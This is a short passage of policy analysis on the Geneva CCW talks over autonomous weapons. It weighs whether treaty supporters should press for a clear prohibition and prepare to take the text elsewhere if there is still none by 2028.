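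But the great powers are not close to accepting real limits in Geneva, which makes that danger smaller. So far they have accepted a definition and general statements about human judgment, and agreed to keep meeting. Supporters of a treaty therefore lose little by using the next two years to press for one clear prohibition while preparing to take the text elsewhere if it still has no prohibition in 2028. A credible plan to leave might also give the United States a reason to offer more, because it would have no veto over a treaty written outside the CCW. The plan is less likely to sway Russia, which has shown little concern about being outvoted.

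Waiting will make autonomous weapons harder to give up, though. They were still rare in November 2026, but with each year more armies will have time to buy them, train with them and build plans around them.
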